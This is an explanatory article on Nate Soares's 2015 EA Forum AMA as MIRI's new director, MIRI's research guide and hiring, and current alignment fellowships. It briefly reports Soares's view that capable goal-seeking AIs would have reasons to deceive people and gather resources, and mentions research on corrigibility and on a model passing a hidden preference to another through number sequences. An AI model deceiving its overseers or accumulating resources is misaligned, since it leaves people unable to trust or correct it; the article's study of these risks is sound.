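# Nate Soares's 2015 AMA on the EA Forum and its advice on entering AI alignment research

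## What was the 2015 AMA, and what was MIRI when Soares answered?

On 11 June 2015, Nate Soares held a three-hour AMA ("ask me anything") on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Ten days earlier, he had become executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of AI systems smarter than people. Some readers asked how they could work on the problem themselves, at a time when the field had very few jobs.

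Readers could post questions starting the day before, and Soares replied between 15:00 and 18:00 Pacific time. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) offered to discuss MIRI's open problems, his plans for the institute, his own history, or "whatever else piques your curiosity". Ryan Carey, who hosted the session, told him nobody expected him to answer everything.

MIRI held a second session, titled "Ask MIRI Anything", on the same forum on 12 October 2016. MIRI (2016) announced five likely participants, all of whom answered questions: Soares, chief operating officer Malo Bourgon, research communications manager Rob Bensinger, research fellow Jessica Taylor and research associate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Several questions were about what had become of MIRI's earlier plans, so the second thread is a useful first check on the 2015 answers.

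### What MIRI was working on

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. MIRI had called its goal "Friendly AI" until shortly before the AMA. When a reader asked why the name had changed, Soares replied that MIRI had consulted Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and that, as far as he remembered, Russell had suggested "AI alignment". The old vocabulary had put some people off. One commenter on an earlier forum post, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, recalled that words like "friendly" and "unfriendly" had seemed silly and anthropomorphic, which made the scenarios seem implausible.

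The word reflects a worry that an AI can be very capable without having good aims. Soares wrote that it looks possible to build a system that plans very cleverly towards a goal most people would find worthless, such as computing more and more digits of pi. He thought that most such systems would have reasons to deceive people and gather resources. To avoid this, he wrote, researchers must learn how to make an AI pursue any chosen goal reliably, how to make it help its makers correct what they see as its flaws, and how to make it learn human values safely from training data.

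Agent foundations is MIRI's name for mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker would work, and most of it bears on the first of those tasks. Soares's favourite illustration was a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He would not know how to write it even with unlimited computing power. He chose a goal that involves no ethics and assumed away any limits on computing, so whatever is still missing must be an understanding of how to reason and act towards a goal at all. MIRI's method was therefore to simplify a problem, identify the parts that nobody could solve even then, and start with those. Soares and his colleague Benya Fallenstein had set out the resulting open problems in a paper known as the technical agenda. MIRI was not trying to build a general AI itself.

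### Soares and the institute he took over

In a post introducing himself on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Soares said he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working in software at Google, and got a job offer soon afterwards. He started in April 2014. In a little over a year he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as main author, and six of the dozen were for the technical agenda. He also put together the research guide, a reading list for newcomers. He had led a school robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two", but had never held a professional leadership post.

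His predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, was leaving for a research position at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, called Soares the first choice for the post and listed technical ability, quick learning and strategic thinking among the reasons. The board agreed unanimously, and Muehlhauser (2015), in *June 2015 Newsletter*, gave 1 June as the starting date. Soares had gone from his first workshop to running MIRI in eighteen months. His quick rise suggests mostly that he was very capable, but also partly that there were few people to choose from.

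MIRI had recently narrowed its work. As the Singularity Institute, it had combined research with rationality training and a conference, the Singularity Summit. By April 2013 it had spun off the training and handed over the conference. After dozens of hours of planning, with advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research towards "Friendly AI math".

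A year later, MIRI saw no reason to change direction. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) describes a division of labour between outreach and technical research. Groups with university ties, such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the newer Future of Life Institute (FLI), were having success with outreach. The AI researchers they reached were starting to ask what the technical research agenda was and what their students could do about it, and MIRI wanted to have an answer ready. It also believed it was the only place offering full-time jobs in this research, and it had found that newcomers to its workshops struggled to contribute without better tutorials and more time with the problems.

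Most of its effort in 2014 therefore went into making the field easier to enter. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), written that March, Muehlhauser counted four full-time technical researchers, up from one, along with 14 technical papers and reports and about $1.24 million in donations. MIRI had also begun to pay for workshops that local groups organised themselves, under the name MIRIx. There were 14 such groups, and around 85 people had attended at least one workshop. Growth still fell short of Muehlhauser's goals, mostly because he lacked the staff to start new recruiting projects.

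By the day of the AMA, the research team was down to three because Soares had left it when he was promoted. Judging by the hiring dates in the review, the three were Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. A fourth researcher was due to join in August. Money was also a constraint. Soares told one reader that ten people giving as much as MIRI's most generous working donors would match the Thiel Foundation's yearly contribution, which was about $250,000 in 2014. He was also hoping for a grant from FLI, and within weeks he announced one of $299,310.

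MIRI was small, but it suddenly had an audience. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had taken up the subject in the press. In January 2015 FLI gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico. Soares wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that he arrived ready to argue that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, and found that nobody needed persuading. The attendees included Russell, Musk, people from Google DeepMind and the presidents of two of the main AI associations. An open letter followed, with a research priorities document that cited MIRI's agenda extensively.

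That consensus is probably not typical of the profession, because the guests had accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI, as the entry for the event at FHI (2015) shows. In the AMA, Soares himself described AI researchers who thought the danger was hundreds of years off, others who thought a truly intelligent machine could not have a stupid goal, and some who would welcome whatever a machine did because it would be humanity's offspring. His expectations for the field over the next five years ranged from "well that was a nice fad while it lasted" to billions of dollars in new funding.

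It is harder to tell how much of the new attention was due to MIRI. Soares said MIRI's biggest success was playing a "pretty big role" in putting long-term alignment on the world stage. Three months earlier, Muehlhauser had written that the 2014 surge was due mostly to other people. The two accounts are compatible if MIRI supplied the ideas and others publicized them. The lesson Soares drew, "don't disregard intellectual capital", suggests that he saw it that way.

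### What readers asked

Carey thanked Soares at the end for answering over 30 questions, which matches the archived thread. Readers asked when human-level AI would arrive and how fast it would improve itself, whether donors should give to MIRI at all, what Soares thought of a sceptical essay by Peter Hurford on unproven causes, and whether he was single. One reader objected that MIRI's stated aim of a good outcome for "humanity" left out every other creature that can suffer. Soares agreed and promised to encourage broader wording.

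When asked which work on existential risk was most neglected, Soares answered plainly that it was policy and international coordination. He wrote that knowing how to build an aligned AI would not be enough, because someone must also make sure that the AI that gets built is aligned, and an arms race between countries would make that much harder. The answer is notable because he led an institute devoted to mathematics, and it should have interested readers who cared about the problem but were not good at proofs.

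Other people also answered questions in the thread. The forum labels each comment, and Soares wrote as So8res; his replies also appear in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*. Bensinger answered a question about whether a totalitarian government might seize an aligned AI, and pointed a reader who asked about the balance between money and talent to Soares's comments elsewhere. Daniel Dewey of FHI answered a follow-up about his own paper on fast takeoff, the scenario in which AI goes quickly from human level to far beyond it.

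### How Soares meant to measure success, and what he meant to change

When asked how MIRI judged itself, Soares first joked that it counted the number of Friendly AIs produced. His serious answer included posts on MIRI's research forum, papers written, papers published (with a separate count for prestigious venues), papers written with outside collaborators, conferences attended, research associates, people who had been to a workshop, the size of the research team, and the money available. He also counted people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result, so a newcomer could count as a success without joining the staff.

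Nearly all of this measures activity or reach. Progress on the core technical problems is the entry that bears on whether the research was working, but Soares called it "very fuzzy" and said that was why he tracked countable things as well. That is reasonable for an organisation of this size, but an institute could do well on every other measure and be no closer to its goal. Soares also had a stricter test. In the 2016 session, he recalled having said that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of a handful of big open problems within five years. He added that he would have lost confidence in the approach without results of that calibre.

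The biggest change Soares planned was more contact with academia. He planned to spend his own time on global coordination and on interested academics, and much less on mathematics. He thought his predecessor, Muehlhauser, would probably have made the same change, and said he had opportunities that Muehlhauser had lacked a year before. Journals had rejected several MIRI papers over their "weird AI motivation", and he now expected this to happen less often. His default approach to researchers who disagreed was to publish papers, go to conferences, and talk to people when they were in town.

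MIRI was short of people, and the same three had to run workshops, assess possible recruits, attend conferences, do new research, write it up and get it published. Soares therefore put growing the team ahead of writing more, and told readers to expect no more papers in 2015 than in 2014, with an improvement from 2016. Once the first team was running smoothly, he might enlarge it further or start a second one with a different approach to alignment, a decision he left to "future-Nate".

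Sixteen months later the plan had partly worked. MIRI researchers had presented papers at UAI, a well-regarded AI conference, and about half of the research team had started on a new agenda built around machine learning, which is close to the second team that Soares had imagined. Bensinger estimated that MIRI spent six hours on research for every hour of outreach, with more of the outreach now going to AI groups. But when a reader asked about the past year's biggest mistake, Soares first suggested that MIRI had spent too much time writing up results and proposals. He also said that MIRI's work tended not to fit standard journals because MIRI deliberately chose problems that academia and industry were likely to leave alone, and approached them in an unfamiliar way. The 2015 plan was therefore in tension with itself, because focusing on neglected problems made it harder for MIRI to publish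 where academics would look.

### The career questions that got no reply

Several of the questions that matter most to someone hoping to enter the field went unanswered in the thread. One reader asked for Soares's techniques for doing good research. Another asked what a research internship paid, on behalf of a friend who had gone to graduate school almost entirely to work at MIRI but had loans to repay. A third asked which part of MIRI's agenda was most accessible to people with the least background, and whether expertise in any area of the software industry would be useful.

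The most detailed of these questions came from an engineering student who planned to finish college in three years, live in a van on less than $14,000 a year, and save enough to live off the interest after about seven years. Only then would the student devote their life to the world's biggest problem. The student asked whether this was better than having a normal career, donating to reduce existential risk, and doing research as a hobby. They were good at teaching themselves but unsure whether they had the mathematical ability to contribute.

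Soares's silence on these questions is not evidence of his views. He had three hours to get through dozens of questions, and the reader who asked about accessibility admitted to being "way late to the party". Carey said there were no plans for Soares to take later questions and suggested contacting Bensinger instead.

Someone also asked which prerequisites the research guide might have left unstated, such as real analysis or some kind of programming. Soares did not reply to that either. Elsewhere in the thread, Paul Crowley offered a little evidence from a MIRI decision theory workshop that was then under way. Crowley was taking part and had not found that lacking a real knowledge of formal logic was much of a barrier.

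## What did Soares tell newcomers to study, and does the list still serve?

A software developer who already knew basic algorithms and machine learning asked in the AMA which mathematics and computer science to learn next. Soares guessed at four steps. The first was to get solid foundations in either set theory or type theory. The second was to learn about AI, perhaps from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook Russell co-wrote. The third was to brush up on probability theory, formal logic and causal graphical models, which are diagrams of what influences what, with probabilities attached. The fourth was to "dive into the technical agenda" and see which open problems were interesting.

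The choice in the first step is between set theory and type theory, two possible foundations for mathematics. Set theory constructs everything, including numbers and functions, out of collections. Type theory gives every object a type, much as many programming languages do.

Soares also told the developer about two documents. The technical agenda was for professionals who already had the skills and wanted to know which problems were unsolved. The research guide was for students who wanted to know what to learn, and it contains most of the detail behind the four steps.

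### What is in the research guide

The guide replaced an older list, Louie Helm's "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers", which had started Soares on the way to MIRI. When MIRI announced the new guide, it promised regular updates as new lines of research opened up. Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* begins with the basics, then covers six research areas, with papers for each, and ends with a list of optional subjects.

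The basics require less reading than the list suggests, because Soares often recommended only the first part of a book. He suggested Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, the first 18 chapters of *Computability and Logic* by George Boolos and colleagues, the first four chapters of E. T. Jaynes's book on probability, and the first five chapters of a book by Judea Pearl on probabilistic inference. He also wanted readers to know John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that if an agent's preferences obey a few consistency rules, a single numerical scale, called a utility function, can represent them. All six research areas use the idea, and he thought the Wikipedia article was enough to learn it.

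Beyond the basics, what to study depends on the research area.

| Research area | The question, roughly | Further study |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can a reasoner learn about a world that contains the reasoner? | Papers, including an introduction to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a program did something that it does not in fact do? | Decision theory, game theory, and five chapters on provability logic (nine for enthusiasts) |
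| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a fact that one could deduce but has not yet deduced? | Four chapters of William Feller's probability textbook, then papers |
| Vingean reflection | How can a reasoner trust another that is smarter? | First-order logic, then papers |
| Corrigibility | How can an AI be made to accept correction? | "A paper or two" |
| Value learning | How can an AI learn what people want? | Papers, and parts of a long work on moral uncertainty |

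The optional subjects are discrete mathematics, linear algebra, type theory, category theory, topology, computational complexity and program verification. Soares wrote that nobody needs them to understand MIRI's research, but that each is a useful extra tool. Type theory is a little odd on this list, since he suggested it to the developer as a possible first step. He was probably adapting the list to a programmer, because type theory closes much of the gap between computer programs and mathematical proofs.

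The AI textbook has a similar history. The first version of the guide left it out because Soares thought people could follow MIRI's current work without knowing how modern AI programs were built. A reader who was trying to build a general AI at home objected strongly, arguing that a theory of safe AI is useless if it depends on assumptions that real programs have to break. Soares answered that Claude Shannon worked out in 1950 how a computer could play perfect chess in principle, without the rules of thumb that chess programs of the time relied on. But he agreed that the knowledge could help and later added the book. By the time of the AMA, he was recommending it as the second step.

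Soares also warned readers not to treat the guide as a syllabus. "Please do not grind away for the sake of grinding away," he wrote. He told them to skip what they already knew, switch research areas if they got bored, and replace or drop any textbook they disliked.

### How the developer might have used it

If the developer had started in June 2015, set theory would have been the safer first choice, since the guide's other books and papers are written for readers who already know it. Soares had reviewed Halmos's book in September 2013, three months before his first MIRI workshop. In *Book Review*, he advised reading all of it, with the last two chapters in reverse order, but doubted how much pure set theory helps in AI research. His "wild guess" was that mathematical logic, model theory and provability theory mattered more.

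David, a later reader who set out to review every book in the guide, was also lukewarm about starting with Halmos's book. In *Book Review*, David called it good but too terse for a first encounter with the subject. Programmers can also waste time looking for a procedure that gets from a function's input to its output, because in set theory a function is only a fixed set of ordered pairs. A developer who had never written a proof would have done better with a gentler book, which the guide allows.

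The developer could then have skipped the machine learning material and read only the parts of the AI textbook that were new to a working programmer. Pearl's five chapters would have covered the graphical models. Halmos has 25 chapters, most only a few pages long, so the four basic books come to 52 chapters, perhaps a year of evenings for someone with a job.

Soares encouraged readers to move back and forth between the basics and the research areas, so the developer did not have to finish all this before looking at a research problem. He suggested understanding the basics, choosing one area, studying it in depth and then trying to contribute. Corrigibility was the quickest area to enter because it was so new that there was hardly anything to read. Vingean reflection took much longer, since it required more logic and had a long series of technical reports that, as Soares admitted, mostly failed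 to explain their motivation.

The fourth step is the weakest part of the advice. Interest is a good reason to keep going through a hard textbook but a poor guide to which problem matters. In the 2016 session, MIRI said the ideal researcher has their own view of how to solve the whole alignment problem and uses it to set priorities, instead of working on "whatever problems catch their eye". The two pieces of advice suit people at different stages, but a beginner who followed only Soares's could become skilled at a problem that did not need solving.

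### How much formal logic did a newcomer need?

Another reader asked how long formal logic would remain the arena for MIRI's work, and so remain useful to a potential researcher. Soares replied that the arena, if there was one, was "math in general", and that logic was one tool among several, alongside probability theory, statistics and linear algebra. He did not expect MIRI to abandon logic on any particular date. Researchers would use whatever tools suited the problem, and programming would become much more important once they understood the problems better.

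Crowley's comment from the decision theory workshop was a reply to this same reader, who he suspected was really asking when ignorance of logic would stop being a barrier. At the workshop he could reason about the assumption that "PA proves that A implies B" without really knowing what PA was. (It is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.)

Crowley's experience is encouraging, but he is only one person, and he was describing how well he could follow a discussion. Proving something new about what PA can prove is harder, and Soares recommended at least five chapters on provability logic for that kind of work. A newcomer could reasonably attend a workshop first and learn the logic afterwards if the problems turned out to need it.

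### How MIRI changed its advice

MIRI promised to update the guide regularly but instead added notices to the top and left most of the text unchanged. In September 2016 it warned that the guide covered only agent foundations and not the new machine learning agenda. It later expanded the basics to include statistics, Andrew Ng's online machine learning course, and a more theoretical textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning*.

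In March 2019 MIRI admitted that it had "only lightly updated" the guide since 2015. It now told people with a background in computer science or software to apply for its workshops and engineering jobs, which required no prior knowledge of its research. In the 2015 AMA, Soares had told the developer to study mathematics. The advice for the same kind of person had changed a lot, though MIRI was now recruiting for different work.

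For those who still wanted to learn about MIRI's own problems, it recommended a new introduction, *Embedded Agency* (2019), about agents that are part of the world they are trying to change. Such an agent has to rely on a model small enough to fit inside that world and think about itself as a physical object whose parts can be modified or work against each other. The article covers four things nobody knows how to do in this situation. It is a better place to start than the old reading list because newcomers can see what the mathematics is for before learning it.

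MIRI also suggested a set of exercises by Scott Garrabrant, the researcher who developed logical induction. In *Fixed Point Exercises*, Garrabrant (2018) gave two answers to people who asked what mathematics to learn for agent foundations. He said that the introductory class in every subfield had helped him much more than the later classes, and that people should learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems. He considered these nearly the same answer because fixed point theorems appear all over mathematics.

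A fixed point of a function f is a value x for which f(x) = x. Fixed points matter for an agent that reasons about itself. Suppose such an agent is told the probability p that it will press a button, and then presses it with probability f(p). The prediction is correct only if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one correct prediction must exist, because f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so it equals zero for some p from 0 to 1.

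Now suppose the agent presses the button exactly when p is below one half. Then f(p) is 1 for any prediction below one half and 0 for any other, so every prediction is wrong. If the agent instead tosses a coin to decide when p is exactly one half, a prediction of one half is correct.

The full sequence, *Fixed Points*, has about 30 exercises in three sets. The topological set covers continuous functions like the one above, in any number of dimensions. The diagonalization set covers the self-referential reasoning behind results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the iteration set is about applying a function repeatedly until the result settles down. The sequence then gives some examples from agent foundations research. Garrabrant said the exercises had no direct connection to AI safety, but he thought they were good preparation. People also find out faster from exercises than from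 a reading list whether they can do this kind of mathematics and whether they like it.

By June 2022 MIRI was instead recommending its own *Alignment Research Field Guide*, a post on how to get into independent research, and a collection of late-2021 conversations among researchers. For further questions it suggested posting on LessWrong or contacting Buck Shlegeris at another organisation, Redwood Research.

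### Which parts are still worth reading

The basics of probability, computability and logic have not changed since 2015, so that part of the list is still useful. Stopping after the first few chapters also fits Garrabrant's experience that the introductory material helps most. The books were never compulsory, and one researcher who had been at MIRI since 2015 later said they had read basically none of them. They recommended the list to people who wanted to understand how minds work and would still want to even if MIRI switched to fighting global poverty. They thought anyone who planned to study mathematics for two years and then ask for a job should talk to somebody at MIRI first.

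The reading for the six research areas is much less useful, except as history. The guide still states that no formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty exists, and the papers it lists on the subject predate logical induction, which MIRI announced in 2016. A student who followed the guide would reach the state of the art from around the time of the AMA. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein that the fourth step leads to, is a good account of how MIRI divided up the problem, but it is out of date as a list of open problems.

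The guide was never much help to people who want to run experiments on trained AI models. Its entries on statistics, machine learning and linear algebra are relevant, but Soares wrote it for research that he said looked "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering". People who want to run experiments would do better to put programming and machine learning first and learn other mathematics as their experiments require it.

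### What AI's mathematical ability changes

In 2015 anyone who wanted a theorem proved needed a person to prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

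This suggests that skill at proving clearly stated theorems is probably worth less to a newcomer than in 2015, because AI can now supply so much of it, while skill at stating the right theorem has probably held its value better. Mathematicians had known exactly what the Riemann hypothesis said for more than 160 years, whereas much of MIRI's difficulty was in finding a precise statement at all. In the 2016 session, MIRI said its ideal researcher could take a thorny philosophical problem and break off parts to formalise. AI may become good at that too, and the Riemann proof is no evidence against it.

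People also still have to check that the definitions capture what was meant, because a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from them. Soares made the same point about program verification in the guide, where he said it remains hard to tell whether a specification describes the behaviour its author wanted. Noticing that a formal statement is the wrong one requires being able to read it, so the basics are still worth learning.

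Type theory now looks like a better choice for the first step than it did in 2015, because the theorem prover Lean is built on it. A developer who chose type theory today could write proofs that a computer checks, and would find out at once when a step was wrong. In the AMA, Soares called making theorem provers easier to use "an important task and a worthy goal", and in *Interview with Nate Soares* he describes trying, for fun, to strengthen Agda, another language based on type theory.

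## Which jobs did Soares say needed filling, and how could someone get one?

In June 2015, a reader asked whether talent or money limited MIRI more. Soares replied that MIRI was "talent-constrained" but in a good position to fix that within six months. Jessica Taylor was due to join in August, and he had "another researcher or two" well along in the hiring process. MIRI was planning four or five more workshops that summer, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had taken over MIRI's rationality training, was running a fellows programme in July. Soares thought MIRI could plausibly hire a handful of researchers by the end of the year, and that money would then probably be the constraint again.

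Another reader asked, for a friend, how to get hired as something other than a researcher. Soares said MIRI would soon advertise for a full-time office manager who could "just Make Stuff Happen" and take daily chores off everyone else. MIRI was also "hurting for researchers who can write fast & well". Before long it would want someone who kept up with the technical research but spent most of their time on outreach and guiding outside researchers. He thought the writing and guiding jobs took a bit less technical ability than making breakthroughs. They were still technical jobs, because explaining a proof requires understanding it.

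None of these jobs was in policy or international coordination, which Soares had called the most neglected work on existential risk. He wrote that he could see things going well only if someone built an aligned AI powerful enough to stop dangerous ones from taking off, or if there was a very large amount of global coordination. The first looked slightly more promising to him, but he strongly supported anyone who worked on the second.

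In his policy answer, Soares said what to work on but not where to apply. One reader asked how to make progress in the area, and another, who was interested in law and ethics, asked what formal input MIRI had into governments, but neither got a reply. The closest thing to a lead was a remark in another answer that people at FHI were thinking about policy interventions.

### The route through workshops

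The instructions for would-be researchers were in the research guide, and the AMA did not repeat them. In the guide's first version, MIRI described "perhaps the shortest path" to a research job. The candidate would study the reading list, go to the nearest MIRIx workshop a few times, then attend one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show that they could contribute. Soares invited anyone who tried this to contact him for guidance and encouragement.

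MIRIx had a low bar for entry. When MIRI launched the programme in 2014, it said that a workshop could be a few friends reading its papers together, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or several days of work on a single problem. MIRI reimbursed the organisers' expenses, and sometimes one of its researchers attended the first meeting, in person or by Skype, to give tutorials. MIRI said openly that it wanted more people to think about AI safety, and that it was also looking for people to invite to its main workshops and to hire.

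MIRI (2019) later gave the fullest account of how a group should work in its *Alignment Research Field Guide*, released for MIRIx groups and other newcomers. MIRI advised founders to start with one or two partners, because a larger group struggles to agree on a direction or even a meeting time. Once the partners enjoyed working together, they could invite three to six more people to a quiet room with whiteboards and elect a president to set the agenda.

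At a typical meeting, everyone would list questions that confused them and split into small groups by interest. After 45 minutes they would regroup to report, take a break and start again. MIRI had found that discussions went best when mostly two people talked at a time. One tries to explain an idea, and the other restates it, draws it or works out what would follow, and waits until the idea is clear before criticising it. Organisers were also advised to estimate what a 15% improvement in the group's thinking, mood and satisfaction would be worth, and to consider spending that much on snacks or asking MIRI to pay.

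The field guide disagrees with the first research guide about when to start research. Soares had put reading first, whereas MIRI now warned people not to think of research as "study, then contribute", since there is always more to read and they may never feel ready. It told them to write down what they did not know how to do, try to solve it, and return to the papers when the problem required it. That is probably better advice for someone who has finished the basics and is wondering whether to read another textbook. But a group without an experienced member could spend months on a question somebody else has already settled.

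The later version of the research guide no longer included MIRIx in the main route. Soares wrote that researchers generally joined either by attending a MIRI workshop and getting to know the staff, or by making progress independently and telling MIRI about it. Workshops could be far apart and had few places. The fastest way to start, he wrote, was to read MIRI's public research forum, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, then find an open problem there, solve it and post the result. This required no invitation or trip to Berkeley, though he admitted that posts on the forum could be "quite opaque".

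### Did Soares's forecasts come true?

The hiring forecast was roughly right. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) counts four new research fellows in 2015, one of whom had joined before the AMA. Most of the details below come from MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015), which also announced a fifth researcher, Mihály Bárász.

| Researcher | Joined | Background | Earlier connection with MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
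| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | Mathematics PhD, data science in industry | Developed a framework that MIRI used in decision theory |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Master's in computer science | Worked with MIRI in her spare time for months |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | Mathematics PhD, stock trading | Co-founded CFAR |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | Mathematics PhD | Summer fellow, forum contributor, then paid research associate |
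| Mihály Bárász | Deferred | Master's in mathematics, engineering at Google | Attended the earliest workshops and led a paper |

Three people joined MIRI between the AMA and the end of the year, including one Soares had already announced. They doubled the research team from three to six. Bárász postponed his start to 2016, and that October MIRI was still describing him as signed on to join.

All five already had some link to MIRI or people around it. Garrabrant came closest to following the guide. He was among the people who wanted to run their own workshops when MIRI suggested the name MIRIx, he impressed the staff at the summer fellows programme, and he regularly posted results on the forum. But he was finishing a doctorate in mathematics, which LaVictoire and Critch already had. The reading list could prepare someone for a workshop, but the people MIRI hired had much more training.

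In 2015 MIRI held six summer workshops, sponsored the three-week fellows programme and paid for 36 MIRIx events. It said the workshops and the fellows programme had led directly to two job offers, to Garrabrant and Bárász. Anyone who followed the route only to get a job at MIRI was unlikely to get one, though Soares had pointed out that the same preparation would help at other institutions.

The funding forecast came true early. Within seven weeks of the AMA, Soares (2015) wrote in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that MIRI would soon be unable to hire more researchers without more money. Donors gave a record $631,957, which met the first two targets of $250,000 and $500,000 but fell well short of the $1.5 million at which MIRI would have hired a "research steward" to recruit mathematicians from around the world.

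By December MIRI was planning to spend $1,825,000 a year. During its winter fundraiser, MIRI (2015) said that being "less funding-constrained" would let it move much faster on several hires it was considering. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) reports a winter total of $351,298, below the $450,000 MIRI wanted in order to be confident of maintaining its growth.

These statements come from appeals to donors, so their emphasis on money is natural, but MIRI started 2016 with over a year of funding in reserve. It slowed its hiring for the first half of that year so that its new researchers could settle in, and more donations would not have helped much with that. Soares was right that money would limit MIRI's plans again, but for a while the number of newcomers its small team could absorb seems to have limited them more.

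MIRI advertised one of the other jobs, office manager, in July 2015 and filled it that year. It gave some of the writing to two interns, Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman, who polished and consolidated old results. It had to put off hiring a research steward because the summer fundraiser did not raise enough money for the post.

### What MIRI looked for after 2015

In the 2016 session, MIRI said it had not found that senior people were more likely to have the instincts it wanted in a researcher, and it did not think a lack of supervision was holding its research back. It would gladly hire senior mathematicians with the relevant skills, but young candidates were at no disadvantage. MIRI was also offering a junior post, the assistant research fellowship, which lasted one or two years and roughly resembled a postdoc.

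Writing was still a bottleneck sixteen months after the AMA. MIRI prioritized candidates who wrote well and quickly, and Soares was still helping with papers because he was a fast writer. MIRI planned to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers but expected to need few extra operations staff, so there would be little room for people like the first reader's friend.

Engineers had better prospects. MIRI (2017) announced hires including Jesse Liptrap, who had a doctorate in mathematics, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at a search startup who had taken part in the first summer fellows programme. Liptrap was one of the working donors whose generosity Soares had praised in the AMA. The engineering student had asked whether to donate or do the research, and Liptrap's example shows that a person can do one and then the other.

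By March 2019 MIRI was recruiting engineers partly through workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had replaced the old research forum. MIRIx was still going, with a new group starting in Irvine, California, and another restarting in Seattle.

In June 2022 MIRI said it was still hiring a little, but less than before, and was not running its workshops for computer scientists at the time. By 2024 it had also discontinued MIRIx, so the main step from the 2015 route still open to newcomers is posting results in public.

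### Who takes newcomers in 2026

Fellowships now do much of what MIRI's workshops once did, on a far larger scale. Fellows get a stipend to work on a research project for a few months, usually under an experienced mentor. One of the largest programmes is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), whose mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for that summer's cohort.

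About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026), so roughly one in 18 got a place. Applicants first filled out a form that MATS expected to take an hour or two. Those who advanced went through reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on which mentors they wanted. The process ran from mid-December to as late as early April. For the first time, MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving each research group to review its own.

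A question about pay went unanswered in the AMA, but today's programmes publish what they pay. MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month for its ten-week autumn fellowship, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. It is moving to three cohorts a year.

In its call for winter 2027, MATS still describes reducing the risks of powerful AI as "talent-constrained", the same word Soares used. That is hard to reconcile with turning away 17 out of 18 applicants. One explanation is that the field is short of people who can already do research without much help, and of mentors to train the others. MATS has nearly one mentor for each fellow, which fits this explanation, but it also has a reason to stress the shortage because its work is training researchers.

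Anthropic runs a fellowship of about four months. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), the notice for the January 2027 cohort, calls for strong Python programming and an interest in the company's mission. It does not call for a doctorate, publications or earlier machine learning work. The research is very different from what MIRI wanted in 2015. In one project Anthropic describes, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, but only when both had started from the same base model.

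People who want to work on policy can also apply for fellowships at GovAI, a research organisation in London. The *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered £12,000 for three months and had no strict degree requirements. GovAI looked for good judgement about which research directions to pursue, and for openness to feedback. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for projects outside traditional research. Past fellows have organised events and managed policy projects, and the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations have proposed work for them. That track might have suited the friend who wanted to help MIRI without being a researcher.

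MIRI now recruits for the work that Soares called most neglected. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for an eight-week fellowship in 2026 with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, paying $1,200 a week. Fellows would spend the first week in Berkeley and then work remotely. Suggested projects included studying how to detect AI training on monitored chips, what legal powers a US president has to halt AI development, and which confidence-building measures from past arms control could help distrustful countries cooperate.

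The team wanted people who cared deeply about existential risk, had experience in research or policy, and could work alone for long stretches. It could not sponsor visas. According to the forum discussion of MIRI's *Announcing*, the target was 5 to 20 fellows, depending on how strong the applicants were. One of the main aims, as with MIRIx, was to find full-time staff. Applications have closed, but people can register their interest in future cohorts.

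## Why did MIRI choose such abstract problems, and did the choice pay off?

In 2015 nobody had a general AI to experiment on, and one reader asked how MIRI could expect its work to be relevant to the people who eventually built one. Soares replied that MIRI was still trying to define the problem precisely. He did not know how to write the diamond program, which showed how much understanding was missing, and he thought that understanding would matter on most routes to AI.

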